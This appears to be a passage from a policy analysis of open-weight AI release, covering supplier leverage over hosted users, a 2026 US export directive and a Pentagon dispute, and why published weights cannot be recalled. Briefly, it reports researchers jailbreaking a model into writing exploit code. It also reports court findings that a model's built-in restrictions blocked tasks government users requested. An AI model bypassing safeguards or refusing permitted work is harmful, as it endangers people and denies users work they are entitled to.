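# Open-weight release as an irrevocable transfer: what it does to a supplier's leverage and to later control of misuse

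## Weights, hosted access and the ways a model can change hands

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Most leading American developers instead keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API), which is called hosted access. The choice matters to governments as well as software buyers, because a ministry that builds its work on a hosted model needs the provider's continuing consent. If the ministry holds the weights, it needs that consent much less, and perhaps not at all.

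### What it takes to run a model and to change it

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment (a token) that could come next. The weights are the function's settings. The Scientific American article *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials: during training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the function predicts text well. When training ends, the weights are fixed, and the developer has them as a file.

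Running the model is called inference. Software splits the user's text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through the weights, layer after layer, to produce probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Anyone who has the weights file, software that fits the model's design, and enough fast memory to hold the weights can do this without the developer.

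Memory is the expensive part of running a large model. The weights need memory equal to their number times the bytes each one takes up. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the requirement for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta with 405 billion weights. It fills 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight and 810 at two, and the longest permitted input adds about 123 more. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip used in the calculation, holds 80 gigabytes and cost roughly $25,000. The one-byte version needs eight chips and the two-byte version twelve, which comes to $200,000 to $300,000 before servers, electricity and staff. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many. Running models of this size therefore requires a large budget or an account at a firm that rents out the chips.

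Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data to change its behaviour. The computer must store both the weights and the information needed to adjust them. For the same Llama model, Solaiman and colleagues estimate that this takes 3.25 terabytes, four times the memory that the full-precision weights occupy. Less demanding methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra numbers. Either way, fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to build a model from nothing, which for leading systems is hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. A recipient who could never have built the model can therefore often afford to alter it. They may improve its Malay or its legal drafting, or they may remove its safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping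 with harmful tasks.

### A hosted query and a local run

When a customer queries a hosted model, the provider receives the text along with something that identifies the account. The provider can check the account, screen the text, record it, run the model, screen the answer and send a bill, and it can refuse at any of these points. In a local run, the recipient's hardware does the same calculation without these checks, unless the recipient rebuilds them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what a developer can do while it still hosts a model: update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor usage, or shut the system down. Once the public can download the weights, the developer can do none of these things to the copies.

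Solaiman and colleagues count among the benefits of local hosting that the user keeps the same version of the model, has stable access to it and depends on no outside party. They list as a drawback that nobody can watch for malicious use.

Many people who use open-weight models run them only on rented cloud machines or through a company that hosts them. The hosting company can see a customer's queries and close the account, but the customer can then use the same model through another host or buy hardware to run it themselves. If a model's weights are private, another company can host it only with the developer's agreement.

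Kimi K3.1 Pro went from hosted access to open weights within two weeks. On 23 October 2026 Moonshot AI opened the model to users of its own apps and API and promised, in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, to release the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Until the weights were released, Moonshot alone decided who could use the model. It can still sell access, but others can now supply the model too.

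A provider may give up control of a model for commercial reasons, without considering the recipients' independence. Moonshot may have had such reasons. In July, three days after presenting the earlier Kimi K3, it had to stop taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, Scientific American reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that publishing the weights lets a company short of chips use the machines other firms have already built.

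### Open weights and open source

Journalists, companies and governments often call open-weight models open source. The Chinese party newspaper People's Daily, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), explains that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few restrictions on the user. Bengio and colleagues point out that most open-weight models don't meet this standard, because the developer withholds the training data and training code and the licence may restrict use. They give Meta's Llama models as an example. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also released under its developer's own licence, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

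The missing data and code would let a recipient examine what went into the model and, given enough money, train a successor. Without them, it has a working model but doesn't fully know how it was made. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, cited this uncertainty to Scientific American as a reason for caution: "We might not know what's in there."

The weights alone are enough to give a recipient control over its copy of a model, because it can run, fine-tune and duplicate the model without anything else from the supplier. A restrictive licence changes what the recipient is allowed to do with the copy, but the recipient still has it.

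### Four forms of supply

Bengio and colleagues arrange the ways of sharing a model on a seven-step scale, from models that no outsider can access, through apps, APIs and fine-tuning by API, to downloadable weights and finally to weights, data and code without restrictions. The scale suits a developer deciding how much to publish, but for a state deciding whom to depend on, it matters more who holds the weights and on what terms. The scale omits two arrangements that are relevant to that decision.

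Hosted access is any arrangement in which the model stays on machines the provider controls. It includes fine-tuning by API, where the customer supplies the examples but the provider keeps the altered model.

A sealed copy runs on the recipient's premises, but the provider encrypts the weights so that the recipient can use the model without reading or copying them. The recipient's data stay on site, and the model may keep running if the network connection is cut. The recipient's protection against the provider depends on the design, most of all on whether the machine needs the provider's regular approval to keep running.

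In a bilateral transfer, the provider gives readable weights to a named recipient, such as an allied government, without publishing them. The two sides agree on terms, and the provider knows who has the model and whom to blame for a breach. In technical terms, the recipient gets everything that a member of the public would get by downloading an open-weight model.

Public release means open-weight release, as defined earlier. It has no named recipients, and after the first few days there is no reliable list of who has a copy.

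| Form of supply | Who can stop use against the user's will | Who sees use | Who can change the model | Who can pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The provider, at any time | The provider | The provider; users only through a service it runs | The provider |
| Sealed copy | The provider, if the design requires its approval and the seal holds | The recipient; the provider only if the machine reports back | The provider, by supplying a new version | The provider, as long as the seal holds |
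| Bilateral transfer | The recipient, over its own users | The recipient | The recipient | The recipient, though the terms may forbid it |
| Public release | Each holder, over its own copy | Each holder, on its own machines | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy |

Zhang places the critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available, which is the right place for a developer considering a public release. A provider's technical control over a particular recipient ends earlier, when the first readable copy leaves its hands. After that, it has no technical means of stopping the recipient, whether that is a treaty partner or an anonymous downloader. A provider can still bargain with a single known holder over what happens to the copy, and has some chance of discovering a leak, but it loses both abilities when publication puts copies in the hands of thousands of unknown holders.

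### The state of open-weight models in late 2026

The strongest models are closed, and the best open-weight models are some months behind them. OpenAI and Google both publish families of open-weight models but, according to Scientific American, offer their most capable systems only through services they control.

The lag between open-weight and closed models depends on what is measured. The research institute Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag is somewhat longer for offensive cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October estimate of six to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro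 performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had matched a June 2026 Anthropic model on three simulated networks built for testing attacks, and that the lag had stayed roughly the same.

The shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. That difference is consistent with developers tuning their models, deliberately or not, to the questions they can see. The estimates also compare only models that outsiders can test, and a developer may hold back a stronger one. Zhang gives the example of Anthropic, which withheld its Mythos model from the public over cybersecurity concerns.

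Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the leading closed models in October but was well behind them by December. On the day of its release, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put its score at 46 to 47, some 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. The model was the same, so the firm had presumably changed its scoring, and the two gaps are only roughly comparable.

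Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In Epoch's data for the spring, the leaders came from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b well below them. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that the phone and car maker Xiaomi took first place among open models in September with MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Moonshot's new model arrived a month later. Not all Chinese models are open, however. Epoch lists several of Alibaba's Qwen models, including Qwen3-Max, as available only through an API.

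According to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because one company may account for thousands of them. AI Singapore, the city-state's national programme, is better evidence of adoption. It built a model for the languages of Southeast Asia on top of Alibaba's Qwen, so it didn't have to train a large model of its own.

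### A service or the model itself

If a single project, or a handful of firms in one or two countries, held the strongest models, everyone else would depend on them and would have to decide whether to accept a service or ask for the model itself.

The public argument over open and closed models is heated, and most participants have a stake in it. Xinhua, the state news agency of China, whose firms lead in open weights, describes the closed approach as an oligopoly in which a few companies and nations monopolise the benefits and risks of AI. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells hosted access, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

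The thesis has two parts. The first is that handing over the weights ends the provider's power to coerce the recipient. Leverage here means the power to win concessions by threatening to withhold something the other side would be harmed by losing. A recipient with its own copy keeps it even if relations sour, so the provider can no longer threaten to take it away. This holds only if the recipient can afford to run the copy, the copy stays useful as newer models appear, and the provider has no other source of leverage, such as the supply of chips.

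Releasing the weights also ends recall, the ability to put every existing copy out of use. If the model turns out to help people build weapons, or if its safeguards prove easy to strip, the provider cannot repair the copies or stop them from spreading. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the model is, on what criminals and hostile states could already do without it, and on whether recall would have worked in time under hosted access.

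Both claims need to be tested, and they are in tension because the power that would let a provider cut off a terrorist group would also let it cut off an ally during a trade dispute. An arrangement that protects recipients from such a cutoff and still allows recall would have to prevent the provider from using that power alone.

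## How hosted access gives a provider power over its users

A provider that can cut off a hosted user has leverage only if the user would lose a lot by being cut off and believes the provider might do it. Scholars of trade and social relations worked out most of the conditions for this kind of leverage long before anyone sold access to a language model.

### What leverage consists of

In the 1930s, Germany gained influence over its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe by trading with them. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), traced this influence to Germany's ability to interrupt the trade. The influence was greater the more a partner gained from the trade, and the longer and more painful its adjustment would be if the trade stopped. Bulgaria depended on the trade more than Germany did, because it made up a large part of Bulgaria's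 commerce but a tiny part of Germany's.

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued more generally in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. Dependence grows with how much the second party wants what the first controls, and shrinks as the second party finds other ways to get it. A provider also depends on its customers for money, so a big enough customer has some power over the provider.

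*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how governments can exploit the few hubs through which much of the world's finance and communication passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can order it to shut an opponent out (the chokepoint effect) or can collect the information that flows through it (the panopticon effect). One of their cases is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure, although it had no dispute of its own with them.

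A provider, or the government with authority over it, has leverage over a recipient when four conditions hold. It controls the supply, so the recipient can't get the same model elsewhere. Losing the model would harm the recipient. The recipient's best remaining option is clearly worse. And the recipient finds the threat to cut off access credible.

A simple formula gives the recipient's loss in the first year:

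L = value of access − value of fallback + cost of switching

Suppose a tax authority gets €100 million a year in value from a hosted model and could get €60 million from the best alternative, both after paying for the service. Switching would cost it another €10 million to rewrite its software and retrain its staff. Losing access would then cost it €50 million in the first year (100 − 60 + 10) and €40 million in each later year, because it pays for the switch only once. If it were certain that refusing a demand from the provider meant losing access for a year, it would do better to accept any demand that cost it less than €50 million.

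L depends more on the gap between the two options than on the quality of the hosted model. If a new open-weight model raises the fallback to 90, L falls to 20, even though the hosted model is no worse. If instead the hosted model improves to 150 and nothing else changes, L doubles to 100.

L measures only the loss, so a provider that lacks exclusive control, or whose threats nobody believes, gains nothing however large L is. The yearly figures can also mislead, because an army in the middle of an operation might suffer more from a two-day outage than a tax authority would from a bad year.

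### The instruments of metering

The crudest way for a provider to put pressure on users is to cut them off. It can apply smaller amounts of pressure through metering, which means setting how much each user may use, at what price and for which purposes, while access continues. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, used several of these controls around its launch of Fable 5 in June 2026. It did so for commercial and safety reasons, but a provider could also use each of them to coerce users.

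Price is the most familiar form of this power. When Fable 5 returned to sale on 1 July after a suspension, many subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for a week, then had to buy credits, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Higher prices ration scarce computing capacity and make large-scale misuse more expensive. A provider could also give a friendly government a discount and withdraw it after a disagreement. But charging more reduces the provider's remaining leverage. If the provider in the example raises its price by 30, access is worth only 70 to the tax authority and L drops from 50 to 20.

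Quotas cap how much a user can do in an hour or a week. They slow down an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, and they spread limited capacity among customers. A provider could also hurt a country by cutting its quota, without any formal breach, and blame a shortage. Customers would have trouble telling this pretext from a real shortage, like Moonshot's in July.

Identity and location checks let a provider keep out known criminals and sanctioned organisations. They also make coercion less expensive, because the provider can cut off users from one country and still earn from everyone else. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so in June it had to shut out all users in order to shut out foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* afterwards advised developers and their customers to consider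 whether they needed controls on users' nationality. If developers add such controls, the next cut-off could be much more precise.

A provider can also sell different versions of the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. Anthropic runs classifiers on Fable, which are smaller AI systems that check for potentially harmful requests. When a classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A provider could use the same routing to send the questions of a ministry it disfavours to a weaker model, with or without telling the ministry.

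Customers agree to usage rules in their contract with the provider. These rules can forbid fraud or weapons work, but they can also forbid lawful activities that the provider or its government dislikes. On a hosted service, the provider can enforce the rules by closing a customer's account. Broader wording gives the provider more freedom to choose which breaches to punish.

Enforcement usually depends on logging. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it can study and stop jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards). It admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A foreign ministry's logged queries could reveal its negotiating position to the provider, an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. Logs would also help a provider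 estimate L for a given customer, since they show how much of the customer's work depends on the model.

An unannounced change to the model or its filters is the hardest use of a provider's power to detect. Anthropic announced a new classifier in June and said it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. CyberScoop expected the classifier to make Fable harder to use for defensive security work. Without the announcement, a customer would have needed to run its own regular tests to notice the change, and those tests would not have shown whether it was a safety fix for everyone or a penalty aimed at that customer.

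Banning these instruments would therefore prevent their coercive use, but it would also remove the means of stopping misuse. Coercion differs from misuse prevention in the provider's reason for acting and its choice of target, and an API user can seldom observe either.

### The US directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department directed it to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

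The letter gave no details of the security concern. It emerged that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Still, The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders also called for the ban to be reversed, arguing in an open letter that it took the best models away from defenders.

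The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 for what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). All the approved organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In a 30 June letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting either model no longer required a licence. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, but not Mythos 5, because it was still coordinating with the government over which further partners, domestic and foreign, could have it.

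Anthropic opposed the directive but complied within hours. Even a foreign customer with an excellent relationship with the company and a contract without loopholes would have lost access. In Farrell and Newman's terms, Anthropic was the hub, and the state with authority over it held the leverage.

The government had the same power over Anthropic. By the time the controls ended, the company had trained the new classifier and published a list of commitments to the government. It promised early access to important new models for testing, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing capacity for government research. Anthropic says the list combines existing work with new proposals, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it the government extracted. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce".

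Most customers probably lost little. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so an ordinary programmer could use a slightly older Claude, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. The loss was greater for organisations that wanted Mythos for security work, for which Anthropic says no other model was as effective. Chatham House reports that the European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later.

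Foreign governments reacted to what the episode implied about the future. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, described it in *Dependence Day?* (2026) as a further step towards making cut-offs of foreign services normal practice. In India, the debate turned to a proposed fund of $5 billion a year and to open-source models, according to Stan's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026).

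Austria urged the EU to look into hosting Anthropic after the US restricted access to AI (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Servers in Europe would not have been enough on their own, because the US directive covered foreign nationals wherever they were and would have bound Anthropic for as long as it remained under American law.

European experts disagreed about the remedy, The Decoder reported. Some wanted heavy joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Investment would give Europe a better alternative if it lost access. Contracts would make a cut-off costlier or less likely, but they offer little protection if the provider's government orders one. This approach would therefore also need a commitment from Washington.

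Competitors saw an opportunity in the ban. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and cited the ban as evidence that customers can't rely on American models; its shares rose 33 percent. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model a day later. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the directive. For the models that appeared within two days, only the timing and marketing could have been a response, because a large model takes longer than that to train and prepare, so these alternatives must have been nearly ready already.

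### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the second case, the buyer was the US military, and it feared the supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out these facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

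At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop the restrictions on its services. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the military's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide unrestricted services. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

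In a four-page memorandum giving the Pentagon's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. The Pentagon repeated the point in court in May, arguing that the company might, in Axios' words, "pull the plug at any time" over its ideological views (*Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

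The evidence didn't support the claim that Anthropic could shut off its deployed models. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to the models once they were running on military systems. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or shut down a deployed model. To replace a model, it had to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before approving it for use. The usage policy was binding only by contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. This arrangement was closer to supplying a sealed copy than to ordinary hosted access, and Anthropic lacked most of the controls that come with metered access. In August the court ruled for Anthropic and found that the government had punished it for its public criticism.

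A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way, two to one, in a parallel case under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security tasks that the Pentagon considered part of the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

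The rulings conflict less on the technical facts than their outcomes suggest. A supplier that can't change the copy a buyer is using still decides how the next version behaves and what it will refuse to do. Testing reduces the risk this creates, but a buyer can't test every request it might make. If a buyer with isolated copies and its own testers may lawfully treat this influence as a security risk, a foreign ministry that sends its queries to an American server has far more reason to worry, because its provider can also read those queries and stop answering them.

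The Pentagon's conduct is weaker evidence of how large the risk was. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael was still writing to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here" on draft contract terms. In April, government agencies were working with the company on using Mythos. The California court found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

In this case the buyer also had leverage over the supplier, as Emerson's account would suggest. The Pentagon threatened to withhold its own business and that of its contractors, so Anthropic stood to lose more than an agreement worth up to $200 million. But the Pentagon depended on Claude more than Hegseth suggested. It demanded that Anthropic continue its services for up to six months after the ban, which gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to switch. Chatham House reports that in June the administration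 made its position a general rule by telling agencies, in a national security directive, to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Few other governments buy enough to set such terms for an American provider.

### Threats that nobody carries out

*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) argues that the European fear is overblown. It describes the June directive as a hasty response to a jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had, and says a government that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do so than ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. Still, the costs were real. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance appeared in 2013, recalls that the leaks drove foreign customers to look for alternatives and that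 the distrust outlasted the reforms that followed.

As far as anyone can tell, Reiners is right about the motive. The US government attached no demand to the directive, and a cut-off without a demand isn't coercion. The June directive showed that the government controls the supply and will accept some commercial damage when it thinks security requires it, but not that it would do the same to win a trade dispute.

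The argument from cost has two weaknesses, however. The Commerce Department made the decision behind the June directive, but much of the cost fell on Anthropic, so the prospect of lost revenue restrains a government less than it restrains a company. The cost also depends on who loses access, and the June directive was expensive because everyone did. A provider that earns half a percent of its revenue in one small country would lose very little directly by cutting off that country alone, although customers elsewhere would notice. Hirschman found the same imbalance in Germany's trade with Bulgaria.

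More importantly, a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. Take the tax authority again, with L at 50, and suppose its government thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of losing access if it passes a law that the provider's government opposes. The expected loss is 5, so the government will drop the law if it values the law at less than 5. No cut-off happens, and perhaps nobody even makes a threat. A count of past cut-offs would miss every such case, so the rarity of cut-offs can't show that the power is unimportant.

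The effect of a possible cut-off is hard to prove, because a government that backs down quietly has no reason to publicize it. There is no well-documented case of a state changing its policy for fear of losing access to an AI model. The visible effects are requests for reassurance and spending on alternatives. Reiners reports that when Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign a declaration on AI supply chains, Viola's first request was for guaranteed access to American chips and models, and that the EU got no such guarantee. Washington may have had several reasons for refusing, but a government that does not rule out a cut-off can still threaten one.

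That hurts Washington too, because worried customers build up their fallbacks and L shrinks. American officials accepted this reasoning for chips in 2025, when they relaxed export controls on Nvidia's sales to China on the grounds that tight limits would hand the market to Huawei. For models, the alternative is often a Chinese open-weight one. Graylin and Rosenwasser put such models at roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, up from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024. Low prices probably explain much of that growth, but a customer that has already moved some of its work to another model will find it easier to move the rest.

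## Why released weights cannot be taken back, in fact or in law

A customer who moves to an open-weight model to avoid being cut off is relying on the developer being unable to withdraw it. People often call open-weight release irrevocable, but they may mean that nobody can delete the copies, that nobody can end the legal permission to use them, or that nobody can stop other companies from offering the model as a service.

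Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A ministry that runs a model on its own servers would hardly notice if every hosting company dropped it, but would have a serious problem if its lawyers decided it had lost permission to use the model. A start-up that pays a host by the token has no copy of its own, so it worries mainly that the host will drop the model. Police who want to stop a gang from using a model for fraud need the gang's copy gone, because ending its licence would not stop the fraud.

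### Why a copy is out of the developer's reach

Copying a model takes little time or money. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Downloading them takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. A 20-terabyte hard drive, which costs a few hundred dollars, holds twelve copies.

The copies are also exact. Anyone can check this by comparing a copy's checksum, a short code that depends on every bit of the file, with the original's. If the two match, the copy contains the same model, and copies made from it will too.

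The website that serves a download can log the account or internet address behind it, and some developers ask for a name before allowing a download. But the developer learns nothing when one holder gives the file to another on a hard drive or through BitTorrent, which lets users send each other pieces of a file without a central server. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent in 2023. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cited that release and concluded that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access" to them.

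A holder also doesn't need permission to run the copy. Much commercial software contacts its maker's server when it starts, and stops working if the server doesn't authorize it. A weights file can't do that, because it contains only numbers. The software that runs the model is usually free and works just as well without an internet connection.

Many users are less independent than this suggests, because they never deliberately save a copy. The standard commands on Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3*, give only the model's name, and the software fetches the files from Hugging Face when it needs them. One command also lets the software run code that Moonshot supplies with the weights. New installations would fail if Moonshot deleted the page, and anyone who downloaded the code again after Moonshot changed it would get the new version. Users can avoid both problems by saving the weights,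 the code and a working version of the software.

### Withdrawn models that stayed available

Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and took it down within hours. The next day, they said in a post that Android Authority reproduced that they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for output such as insults and threats. By then, several people had downloaded the weights and reposted them on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

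OctoAI, a company that hosted models for paying customers, had launched WizardLM-2 just before the withdrawal and kept it running. It then arranged for the testing firm Vijil to run the toxicity test that Microsoft had missed. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports a score of 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for the Mistral model it was built on. OctoAI had a commercial reason to welcome that result, but the scores give no reason to think the release did much harm. The copies would have been just as hard to remove if the model had failed badly.

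alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, one of the re-uploads, was still on Hugging Face in July 2026, with 9,808 downloads in the previous month. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page still gave a price for a hosted version that May, although it showed too little recent traffic to chart. The researchers had also announced a version with 70 billion weights but had not yet uploaded it, and that version seems never to have got out. Microsoft could still hold back a model before the first download, but not a few hours after it.

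Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, was a more serious case. A Stanford team had found links to sexual images of children in its training database and had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce abuse images. On 29 August 2024, the New York company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, days after a Berkeley researcher had asked why it was still there, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models, so it may not have been trying to recall the model.

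If it was, it failed, because a community copy was in place by 7 September, nine days later. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 2.36 million downloads for that copy in November 2025, though programs that fetch the model automatically probably account for many of those. When the user aki0327 complained on Hugging Face's forum that the original page had gone, another user named a copy with the same content. Another copy, flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was online in August 2026.

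Hugging Face had already left the model up after one takedown request. When Runway first published the model in October 2022, Stability AI, Runway's partner in the project, asked Hugging Face to remove it. In a thread entitled *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request.

Google's Gemma shows the difference between ending a service and recalling a model. In autumn 2025, Gemma generated false criminal allegations against the US senator Marsha Blackburn. In a 31 October statement quoted by VentureBeat, Google said Gemma was no longer available in AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Developers could still use it through the API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), and Google did not try to withdraw the weights.

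Senator Marsha Blackburn was not satisfied and wrote a second letter, which her office published in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She pointed out that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications that Google didn't control, and she told Google to shut its models down "until you can control them". Google could have shut down its hosted Gemini models within minutes, but it could not have shut down Gemma because other people already had copies of the weights. By April 2026, Gemma had been downloaded more than 400 million times and had more than 100,000 variants, according to Google's *Gemma 4* launch announcement.

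Some time after that launch, users of Google's API found that the older Gemma 3 models had stopped working there. One user wrote in the forum thread *Gemma 3 API not working* that the models had often done their tasks perfectly. People who had their own copies of Gemma 3 could still use them.

None of the three companies seems to have gone to court over the copies, so these cases show that a developer achieves little by taking down its own page, but they don't show what a more determined developer could achieve. The cases also all involve popular models. GitHub told NTIA that even public content on the internet is obscure by default, and a model that only a dozen people download could well disappear. But a developer can't count on that with a model it badly wants to recall, because people have a reason to save a model that is unusually useful or dangerous.

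### What the licences permit

Depending on the licence, a company can lose the right to use a model's weights even if nobody can delete its copy. Licences for open-weight models differ a good deal.

The Apache License 2.0 gives users the firmest promise, because it describes its copyright licence as perpetual and "irrevocable" (SPDX, *Apache License 2.0*). Users must meet some conditions when they pass copies on, such as including the licence, and they lose a separate patent licence if they sue anyone for patent infringement over the work. Otherwise the licensor has no right to withdraw its permission. WizardLM-2 carried this licence, so Microsoft could not withdraw permission from the people who re-uploaded it, assuming Microsoft's researchers had the authority to grant it.

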